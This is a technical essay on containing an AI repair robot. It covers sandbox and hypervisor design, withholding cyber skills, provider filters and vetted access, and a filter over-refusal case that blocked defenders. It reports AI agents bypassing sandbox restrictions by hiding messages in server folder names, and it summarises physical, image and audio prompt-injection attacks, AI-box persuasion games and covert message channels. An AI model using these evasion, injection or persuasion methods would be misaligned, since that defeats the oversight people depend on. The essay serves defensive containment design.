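### Permitted services are part of the barrier

A service that the sandbox may contact usually has more access than the sandbox does, which is the reason for having it. For example, a package server can reach public collections that the sandbox can't. If a program in the sandbox can make the server fetch an address that the program chooses, the program gains the server's access. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The firewall doesn't block it, because the sandbox connects only to a permitted server.

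Two sandboxes with no link to each other can also communicate if both can write to the same server, because one can leave a message for the other to find. OpenAI's agents did this with the package server, first by saving files and then, after OpenAI restricted what they could do there, by putting messages in folder names. OpenAI had also blocked the weak points it knew about, but agents found another way through the server within days.

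Choosing a simpler service is a better defense than fixing individual flaws. The builder should ask what the service can reach, whether users can write to it, what they can make it do and how much code it contains. A program that only serves files from a fixed folder is much easier to defend than a package manager with user accounts, add-on scripts and forgotten old features. The service should also run behind its own firewall, with only the outside access it needs.

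The same reasoning applies to the relay that holds the API key, the machine that collects the logs and the shop computer that prepares updates. OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace every supporting service that high-risk jobs can reach, since a weakness in any one service can defeat its barrier.

The security engineer akingscote (2026) writes in *Sandboxing and AI* that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for an agent that writes code on someone's own computer, but that tests of hacking ability need a whole set of security systems, with nested barriers and monitoring throughout. Every extra system takes work to maintain, so a small team will be safer with a few barriers it understands.

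### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose *Guillotine*, a hypervisor for models that might threaten humanity. They assume the model will study the hypervisor to defeat it, so they want to remove the shared hardware through which the model could learn about it.

An ordinary hypervisor and its guests take turns running on the same processor. Guillotine would need a new kind of chip with two sets of cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions. The model's code would run on one set and the hypervisor on the other, each with its own memory and caches. No wire would lead from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so a software bug could not give the model access to it.

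Private wires from the hypervisor would let it pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, run them one instruction at a time or cut their power. The hypervisor could also lock the memory so that the model couldn't add new executable code or rewrite existing code. Mickens and colleagues see this as a defence against a model that tries to improve itself.

The model would have no direct access to a network card, a disk or even the graphics processors that do most of its calculations. To use a device, it would write a request in a small shared area of memory and signal the hypervisor. The hypervisor would examine the request, operate the device itself and put the answer in the shared area. The hardware would limit how often the model could signal, so that it couldn't overload the hypervisor.

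Before loading a model, a control computer would check that the chip and the hypervisor were genuine. The chips would resist tampering and show signs of any attempt, and people would inspect them regularly, partly in case the model had talked a technician into adding hardware. Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. Such proofs take a great deal of work, but this one would be easier because the hypervisor would have so few jobs to do.

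Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The first is normal operation, the second restricts the model's inputs and outputs, and the third cuts off its access to all devices. The fourth cuts the power and unplugs the cables, the fifth physically damages the cables, and the sixth destroys the installation, for example by fire or flooding. Three of seven administrators could tighten the isolation, but it would take five to relax it, so a model that had persuaded a few of them couldn't get itself released. If the hypervisor and the control computer lost contact, the system would shut down and disconnect.

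The paper describes a design but reports no measurements from a working machine. Much of the response depends on a detector of bad behaviour, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box that someone else will supply. They would also allow network connections, though each Guillotine system would identify itself to the computer at the other end and refuse to communicate with other Guillotine systems. Identification lets the outside computer take precautions, but the connection could still do harm. Developers would have to pay for special hardware, so the proposal includes laws requiring it for the riskiest models and reduced legal liability as an incentive.

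The security writer Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, took the paper's main point to be that many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical means of enforcement. The paper is persuasive on that point. Most of its hardware is out of a repair shop's reach, but a builder can copy several of its ideas with ordinary parts. These include separate processors, a narrow path for requests, and a rule that it takes more people to loosen a restriction than to tighten it.

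### The bench robot's configuration

The bench robot should have an air gap, with both of its models on board or on a computer in the back room. One model moves the arms, and the other listens, plans and speaks. The builder should leave out the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips rather than disable them in software, since software can enable them again. If the back-room computer is necessary, a single cable should connect it directly to the robot, without a network switch that could accept a third plug.

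The models and the harness can run in a virtual machine, which protects the logs and the update software from mistakes by the model. A separate controller with its own processor should enforce the limits on the arms' speed and force. It should accept only movement commands in a fixed format, reject any that exceed the limits, and put the soldering iron back in its stand if commands stop arriving.

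Manuals can be stored on a disk that the robot can read but not change. Twenty thousand manuals of 20 megabytes each would take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If a device's manual isn't there, the robot says so, and a member of staff reads the model number from the label and looks for the manual on the shop's own computer. Staff shouldn't type a web address that the robot has dictated, because that would let the model send a message through them.

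A manual from the internet may contain hidden text or active code. The staff member can remove both by converting the pages to plain pictures, which the robot can read, before adding the manual. A visible sentence written to mislead the model would remain, so someone should also skim the pages.

Updates and new manuals should arrive on discs instead of USB drives. A read-only disc drive cannot write data for someone to carry out, and a Blu-ray disc can hold 100 gigabytes, enough for many models that would fit on a robot. The drive sits behind the locked cover, and the technician starts the robot in an update mode in which neither model is running.

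In that mode, the separate controller checks the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced for that exact file. A valid signature shows that the file came from the manufacturer and hasn't been altered since. The update could still be harmful, because the manufacturer may have made a mistake or lost control of its key. The shop should therefore keep the previous version on disc and require two people to approve any update that adds a tool or a channel. To train the system for new kinds of repair, the manufacturer can collect the examples, adapt the model on its own computers and send it out on disc in the same way.

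If no local model is good enough, the nearest alternative is a single connection to a remote model. The shop would need a relay outside the robot to hold the key, a provider that has switched off web search and every other online tool, and two firewalls with different passwords and, ideally, different administrators. The robot would no longer have an air gap, and the builder would have to add the provider, the relay and both firewalls to the channel list.

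## Withholding cyber tools and cyber skill

An air gap keeps the bench robot from connecting to distant computers, but customers bring computers to its bench all day. The builder therefore also has to limit what the robot can do to the computers in front of it.

The builder can withhold attack software, general-purpose tools, credentials and skill. Attack software is written for breaking into computers, and includes password crackers and collections of exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a system to make it do something its owner didn't permit. General-purpose tools, such as a command line or a code interpreter, run whatever instructions the model writes. Credentials let the model into a system without an attack. Skill is what the model has learned about finding and using flaws, and is stored in its weights.

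Removing attack software mainly slows an attacker down, because the attacker then has to write and debug its own exploits. Removing general-purpose tools has a much larger effect, since the model can then run only what the builder provided. Removing credentials closes the easiest route into most systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents that broke into the company in July collected cloud credentials and used them to move between internal systems. Removing skill would make attack software, general-purpose tools and credentials less dangerous in the model's hands, but skill is the hardest of the four to remove, and its removal is the hardest to verify.

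In a repair shop, the credentials to worry about belong to customers, who often hand over a phone along with its PIN. The robot doesn't need the PIN to replace a screen. If a test requires an unlocked phone, the customer or a staff member can enter the PIN out of the camera's view.

### A code interpreter can replace the missing software

If the builder deletes every attack program from the robot but leaves a code interpreter, perhaps for calculating resistor values, the model can replace the deleted software in a few minutes. It can write a program to test passwords, for example, then run it, read the error message and correct the mistake. Ordinary programming languages include functions for opening files and connecting to other machines, because legitimate programs need them too.

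Frontier models can now do much harder work than this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI's newest security model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model managed 166 with the same research harness. The new model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI rates the new model's cyber ability as Critical, one step above its predecessor's High rating.

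Defenders have seen similar results with Anthropic's models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that selected organisations given access to those models through Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

A model small enough to run in a repair shop will be weaker than these. But Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models lag by months rather than years, and a robot may stay in service for a decade. Its builder should assume that some later update will give it this level of skill.

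Builders can easily leave a general-purpose tool in place by accident, such as a spreadsheet that runs macros, or a text editor if the robot automatically runs files saved in a certain folder. For each tool, the builder should check whether the model can use it to write instructions that a machine then carries out. If it can, deleting attack software from the same machine achieves little.

### Taking the skill out of the model

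To try to keep a model from learning to attack computers, developers can run a classifier over its training data and discard whatever it flags before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering on text about biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. This was more than ten times the resistance achieved by methods applied after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

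Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology. A developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good software, but a description of how a memory error lets an attacker take control also helps a model write code without such errors. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. The bench robot has a disk of manuals and a camera, so it could read what was left out of its training.

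Unlearning tries to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one unlearning method and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The method changes the weights so that hazardous text produces scrambled activity inside the model, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before. One small model's score on the cyber questions fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one percentage point.

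Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous abilities from unlearned models by training them on as few as ten unrelated examples, so most of the knowledge was still there. Anyone who has the weights can easily do the same. A low score on a multiple-choice test after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the skill is gone, and such a test doesn't measure whether a model can break into a computer system.

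A developer can also try to hold cyber ability down during training while other abilities improve, for instance by leaving out exercises that reward successful attacks. OpenAI's experience with adding security training suggests that this will be difficult. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra security training. The specialised model was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one test. However, Sol did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limit of 300 turns, and was also better at finding and reporting flaws. Much of the skill seems to come with general ability at programming and long tasks, so leaving out the specialised exercises wouldn't make a model harmless.

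Training a model to refuse is different from withholding tools or skill. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work. Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% after OpenAI removed the outer filters, so its own refusals accounted for nearly all the requests it didn't complete. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Sol's exploit results show that it had plenty of skill, but it usually declined to use it when asked in this way.

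Refusal training is a weak form of containment because it relies on the model's dispositions, and the bench robot's design is meant to work even if those turn out to be bad. Someone else who has the weights can also remove the training. Forkast describes a *Financial Times* investigation from May 2026 in which a free tool stripped the protections from major downloadable models within minutes, with no retraining. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose uploaders label them free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026). ThreatDown has a commercial interest in the figure, and downloads don't show how many people used the models for attacks.

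In the repair shop, the robot's model can't retrain itself if it can't write to the disk that holds its weights. Removing its cyber skill could therefore help for as long as that restriction holds, even if a thief with a copy of the disk could restore the skill. A builder choosing between two equally good models should take the one with less cyber skill, but shouldn't count the missing skill as a barrier.

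### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Because it runs outside the model, it can stop a harmful action that the model has already selected. Anthropic runs such filters in real time on its generally released models, including Claude Fable 5.

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do every day. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging and patching. Low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, fall in between and help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic also blocks many of these, because a filter that blocks only clearly dangerous requests will miss some dangerous ones. It calls this the safety margin, and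 made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

According to SC Media, the check has two stages. The first examines the model's internal activity for signs of misuse while it works. If this raises a flag, a second classifier makes the final decision. Running the more careful second check only on flagged traffic presumably saves computation.

The filters have held up fairly well against attempts to bypass them. SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of task. Anthropic judged that breaking the filters is extremely difficult but not impossible. The company can also repair a filter whenever someone finds a hole, which is an advantage over safeguards built into a downloaded file.

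It is harder to judge how much legitimate work the filters block. When a filter triggers, Fable 5 hands the request to a weaker model, and early data showed no handover in at least 95% of sessions. That is reassuring for most users, but if only 3% of sessions concerned security, the filters could divert every one of them and the figure would still be true. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests the filters diverted routine incident response and basic forensics, though this was one expert's experience.

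A made-up example shows why defenders notice filters so much. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the others will block 95 requests from attackers and 990 legitimate ones. The provider can make the filter stricter or looser, but it can't fully separate the two groups, because an attacker and a tester may send identical requests.

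These measures work only where the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads a model can choose not to run a filter with it. A robot builder can put a filter on the separate controller, where the model can't reach it, but the filter would need constant updates to keep up with new attacks, and the air gap slows those updates. For a robot that is permitted only a short list of actions, a rule that rejects all others is simpler and stronger.

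### Different access for vetted defenders

If the request looks the same either way, the provider can check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI shifting its emphasis in April from restricting what its models can do toward checking who may use them. Anthropic similarly gives a small group of defenders access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

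Anthropic reorganised its scheme in October 2026, replacing two earlier programmes with the three tiers set out in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI has had a two-tier scheme, called Daybreak, since August.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident response, malware analysis |
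| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations, vetted jointly with the US government | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids, with the fewest restrictions |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the outer filters, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced work | Models trained for security work, with far fewer refusals |

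OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal statements from its customers. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group within Daybreak Red, and plans to extend it to the rest. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the gradual release to concern about how the model could be misused.

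Selective access doesn't stop a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account from using the unfiltered model. Vetting users also doesn't prevent the model's own mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misalignment as well as misuse. A provider that lifts the filters therefore has to rely more on containment, and OpenAI advises customers to run these models in sandboxes without access to the open internet or sensitive systems.

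Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further option that requires less trust in the user. Customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code without talking to it. They choose a code collection and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve every fix. Customers cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. The bench robot can apply the same idea to the model instead of the user, by limiting what the model can ask of its tools.

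### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, safeguards hindered Hugging Face's urgent investigation of the intrusion. Its team wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, and first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

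The team then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the analysis stayed in-house, the stolen credentials mentioned in the log never went to another company.

Critics of safeguards can read this as a case where filters hindered only the defender. Randolph Barr, head of information security at Cequence Security, pointed out in SecureWorld that the attacking agent worked without usage restrictions while the victim's investigators ran into them. GLM-5.2's success supports this argument. If a free model was good enough to untangle the attack, criminals could also use it with its protections removed, and filters on hosted models would deny them only whatever extra ability those models have.

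The other reading is that the filters were too crude and legitimate users had no quick way past them. Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 list log analysis and incident response as benign, so by that standard the blocks were errors. OpenAI had also reduced the attacker's restrictions for a test, so the intrusion is a poor example of safeguards failing to stop a criminal.

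Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered verified incident responders a way around the filters. That was an overstatement, since both companies already had access programmes for vetted defenders. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack, which suggests that the practical problem was enrolment, because a company under attack on a weekend can't wait for its application to go through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates, so Hugging Face's trouble was not unusual.

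The second reading fits the facts better, although the first is right about the harm. One blocked investigation can't show whether filters do more good than harm, because attackers who give up after a refusal don't report it. On either reading, Hugging Face is right to advise defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it, before they need it.

### What the bench robot may run

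Good local models make the bench robot possible, but a builder who uses one can't rely on a provider's filters. The model may have considerable cyber skill and only its own refusals to restrain it. The builder should therefore concentrate on withholding tools and credentials, and give the robot a short list of fixed functions instead of a command line.

Each of these functions is a small program that does one job, and most would operate instruments on the bench. The robot could measure a voltage or resistance, set a power supply within safe limits, display a signal's shape and test a capacitor. Through a read-only cable, where one is available, the robot could also read a battery's charge count, a disk's error count or a laptop's temperatures.

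People can check every command on a fixed list of functions. Twelve functions with 20 settings each allow 240 commands, and a tester could try all of them in a day or two. A command line that accepts 40 characters, from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, allows 95⁴⁰ commands, or about 10⁷⁹. Nobody can test all of those, and a list of forbidden ones would always be incomplete. Even with a fixed list, the builder has to think about sequences of commands, such as raising a voltage step by step while a damaged battery is connected.

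Careless programming can turn a fixed function back into a command line. Suppose the function for reading a disk takes the disk's name as free text and pastes it into a system command. The model could then add a second command after the name, and the computer would run both. The function should instead accept only a number from a list of connected disks. It should also return numbers or standard codes where possible, because a device can report any name its owner gave it, including a sentence that reads like an instruction to the robot.

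For laptops without a read-only connection, a staff member can unplug the internal disk and start the machine from a test disc. The laptop then tests its own memory, screen and fans and displays the results, which the robot reads with its camera. Jobs that require writing to a device, such as reinstalling a phone's software, should stay with a human technician. The robot could do some of them well, but a mistake or a hidden change would leave the shop on the customer's device.

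When the robot needs a function it doesn't have, it can say so, and a technician can take the measurement by hand and note the request. If the same request keeps coming up, the manufacturer can write and test a function for it and include it in the next update. For the resistor values, a calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs is enough.

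## Leaving sight, hearing and speech

A list of fixed functions limits what the bench robot can do, but the model still chooses which function to run and when, based on what the camera and microphone pick up. Anyone who can show text to the camera or speak near the microphone can therefore influence the robot without access to its software.

Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The attacker places an instruction in material that the model is only meant to examine, such as a document or a photograph, and the model follows it. This works because the model receives its owner's orders and the material as one stream of input, and has to work out from context which words are orders. Training makes the model better at telling them apart but doesn't make it reliable. For the bench robot, the material includes every label inside a radio, every sticker on a case and every voice in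 the shop.

An air gap doesn't block malicious instructions that a robot sees or hears. It does limit the damage, since a hijacked robot still has no browser or email account. The attacker could only make it sabotage a repair, misuse an arm or say a secret aloud.

### Instructions the camera can read

The experiment closest to the bench robot's situation comes from Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Each model received an order and an overhead photograph of a real workspace with a printed note on the table. The experiment used 20 misleading notes and one harmless one, over 5,670 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash did what the misleading note called for 29.4% of the time, GPT-4o 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B only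 5.0%. The harmless note never caused such an error.

Notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the model's instructions were phrased, while notes that looked like ordinary signs never worked. Both models were easier to mislead when their instructions spelled out the sorting rule, apparently because this gave the note a rule to replace.

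The models also had to explain their plans, and in 99.9% of the successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read it and deferred to it. GPT-4o obeyed 77% of the notes it mentioned and Qwen only 21%, so a builder can test how often a model obeys such notes before choosing one. However, no arm moved in the study, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

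Newer models are still vulnerable. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 questions about scanned documents, with a line of text added to each image to trigger an unrelated tool. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the tool the attacker wanted with exactly the right details. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An older method, which simply wrote the request in the image, succeeded 0% to 18% of the time against the same models.

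The difference came largely from practice, since an automated process tried many wordings on each model and kept improving the best one. Text developed against Claude worked on GPT-5.5 only 20% of the time and on Gemini 39% of the time. An attacker can't try hundreds of stickers on the bench robot without someone noticing, but if the robot runs a downloadable model, the attacker can practise at home on an identical copy. The three downloadable models in the study called the attacker's tool in 85% to 100% of cases.

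Chen, Tsai and colleagues also attacked a simulated software agent in a group chat. Text messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5, but a message with an image succeeded in 90% of cases. The agent then wrote the attacker's sentence into a file that it loads every time it starts. A builder should therefore test the robot's senses together as well as separately, and keep the robot's saved memory separate from its standing instructions.

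A person standing at the bench may not notice an attack made through images. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that hid instructions in images and succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 58% on GPT-5 and 2% on Claude 4.5. The low figure for Claude is only weakly reassuring, because a later Claude model followed instructions in visible text in nearly half of cases.

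Some attack success rates measured in the laboratory are probably too high for a real room. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) passed the hostile text straight to the models without a camera, and describes its success rates as an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes. The drop may be small if the sign is clear, though. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), misleading signs worked in simulation up to 73% of the time on a drone choosing where to land and up to 82% on a driving system. On a real robotic vehicle, under varying light and viewing angles, the best success rate was above 87%.

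### Instructions the microphone can hear

Sound is harder to control than sight because it comes from every direction. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played an attacker's commands to 11 models while a user was speaking. Some commands were too high-pitched for humans to hear, while others sounded like noise, were too fast to follow or were in a foreign language. On average, the models followed them in 49.4% of cases. The tests took place in an environment where tool calls had no real effect.

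Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69.1%, and also one of the best at following ordinary instructions, completing 93% of them when nobody interfered. The least vulnerable, a small version of Gemini 2.5, completed only 42%. Its apparent resistance may come partly from failing to understand speech, so choosing a weaker model is a poor defence.

Attacks through sound can work better when the attacker has the model's weights. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that listeners would take the changes for a natural echo. Average success rates on 13 models ranged from 79% to 96%. The recordings also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft take actions that their users hadn't authorised. In a repair shop, a customer could play such a recording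 from a phone and say, "This is the noise it makes." The phone's small loudspeaker and the noise of a busy room would probably weaken the attack, but a builder shouldn't count on that.

### Defending the senses

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against their printed notes. The simplest was an added instruction to ignore any text in the scene. It cut the attack success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o, which still followed some notes every time under one form of the order. In the second defence, the same model checked the finished plan against the original order in a separate call, which reduced the success rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. The checker saw the same photograph, including the note, so the note could mislead it too. In the third, software blanked out all text before the model saw the image, and no attack succeeded.

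A robot can sort plastic fruit without reading, but it needs to read to repair a radio. If it can't read "630 V" on a capacitor, it is less useful and more dangerous. A compromise is to blank out the text and have a separate program pass on only the pieces that fit an expected form, such as a voltage or a part number. "630 V" would get through, but a sentence addressed to the robot wouldn't. The program would also remove helpful sentences, such as a warning to discharge a part before touching it, unless the builder had added them to the accepted forms. It wouldn't block instructions hidden in a picture in a form it doesn't recognise as text.

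A builder can also have the robot accept orders only from identified people, but recognising them by voice is difficult in a shop. Liu and colleagues built a defence that separates overlapping sounds, compares the speakers and blocks the input if a second voice seems to be giving a command. It cut the success rate of one inaudible attack from 71% to 2%, but that of another only from 82% to 34%. False alarms were rare in a street or a park but rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. A repair counter on a busy Saturday probably sounds more like the cafeteria. The defence is also less reliable against recordings or clones of the user's own voice.

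A key or keypad is more dependable. A staff member enters the job, and the separate controller then permits only the functions that job needs. The system can use what a customer says as evidence about the fault, but nothing the customer says can unlock a function. A misleading remark could still cause a wrong diagnosis, as it could with a human technician.

The controller can wait for a person to press a button before carrying out the few acts that could do serious harm, such as connecting a repaired device to mains power. It should display the actual command, because a hijacked model might describe it falsely. Few acts should require confirmation, because each one takes time and people who have to approve forty steps a day soon stop reading them.

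### Anyone who listens can act for the system

The robot's voice has no direct effect on a computer, but the people who hear it have phones. The robot can get slow access to the network by asking a customer to look up a circuit diagram and read out the result. If it asks someone to plug in a cable, it may get a fast connection.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general version of this argument. They imagine an AI system that may speak to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to use its advice to create new technology. Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so in effect she becomes the system's arms and legs. If the system's advice is useful, someone will act on it, and the system will affect the world through that person even if it doesn't trick them.

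This is a strong objection to boxing a system whose inventions nobody can check. It applies less to a repair shop, where a technician can understand most of the advice and test whether the radio works. The robot can also do its job without anyone acting for it elsewhere, so the shop can treat any request to do so as a fault. People would still have to refuse the request, and there is some evidence on how well they do that.

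### The AI-box games

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recalls that he began playing the AI-box game because people kept asking why developers couldn't simply keep an AI isolated in a computer. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper, who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily.

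The first two gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, played in 2002. Yudkowsky promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, but both let him out. He later played three more games against opponents who staked up to $5,000, and he lost two of them, according to *AI-box experiment*.

Other people got mixed results too. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 games played by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. He often, but not always, persuaded them. A player called Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, then lost two games against people who had bid to play. One of the losses lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage was paid $300 to play it and would have received another $750 for winning.

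The games show that another human can, in one evening, persuade some people who are sure they will refuse, but there were too few games, between players who chose one another, to tell how often this would happen. Only a few dozen were played. Yudkowsky never published his conversations, so nobody can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work outside a game. Gatekeepers also knew that nothing real would escape.

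The AI-box games differed from a shop in ways that could make persuasion either easier or harder. The rules kept gatekeepers in the conversation, whereas a commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said that, faced with a real boxed AI, he would think about its request overnight and consult other people. But gatekeepers also knew that their job was to refuse, unlike a customer with a broken radio. The robot would also meet far more people. If it talked to 20 customers a day for 300 days a year, and one in a thousand would agree to an odd request, six people a year would agree.

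### What the large experiments measured

Recent persuasion experiments involve thousands of people, but nearly all the experiments concern politics. The most realistic, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny fraction of the normal spread of opinion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the secret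 persuasion by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The secret campaign had little effect largely because the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It never raised it with 40% of the people in that group, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the political danger.

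A robot that talks only about repairs would have even fewer chances to change anyone's politics. But the requests that matter for containment, such as asking someone to look up a diagram or plug in a cable, come up naturally during a repair, so the result from the open conversation may be the better guide to them. Neither figure measures how readily people agree to a small practical favour, which is presumably easier to get than a change of political opinion.

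Other studies suggest the builder should take the robot's voice seriously, because AI can persuade people in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, and found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human experts, including elite debaters, on British policy and donations of real money to a charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

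Experience seems to protect people to some extent. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people followed an AI's advice less over repeated exchanges once they had seen it prove unreliable. A customer who visits once has no chance to learn this, unlike staff who work beside the robot every day. A software update could also make the robot more persuasive, since *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were better at changing people's minds.

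### Narrowing what the system can say

Fixed answer formats are the tightest restriction on speech short of silence. The model picks a part, a fault and a remedy from lists, and other software speaks a standard sentence. With 400 parts, 25 faults and 10 remedies, there are 100,000 possible sentences, none of which is a request. This removes nearly all of the robot's power to persuade. It is less effective against secret messages, because each sentence can carry up to 16.6 bits, so five could encode a random twelve-character password for a listener who knew the code. The format also makes the robot much less useful, since it couldn't explain an unusual fault or answer an unforeseen question.

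A limit on length leaves the robot free to choose its words. Sixty words are enough to explain most repairs, and a cap of a few minutes per customer would prevent the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best. A staff member would have to finish explaining complicated faults. Neither limit would stop the robot from making a short request, such as "Could you plug this in?"

Limiting what the AI can talk about requires a filter that checks each sentence before the loudspeaker plays it. The filter can block politics, personal questions and any request to connect, send, buy or look up something. It will sometimes block useful sentences, such as advice to install a security update at home. It will also miss some requests, because a model can phrase the same request in many ways.

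The shop could instead let the robot talk only to staff, who would then talk to customers. This replaces thousands of untrained listeners with a few who know the rules and can compare what it tells them. It takes up staff time, and customers can't question the robot directly. Familiarity may also be a problem. Tuxedage's account advises gatekeepers never to play against a friend and to resist any sympathy for the AI, which may be difficult for a technician who has worked beside a helpful robot for three years.

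Recordings let the shop find out what the robot said, but only after someone has heard it. If staff check one conversation in 20, they have a 95% chance of missing a single bad one. Recordings also capture customers' private remarks, so the shop has to ask permission, protect the files and delete them on time. A separate program can search the transcripts for requests, provided it has no network connection or email account that an instruction hidden in a transcript could make it use.

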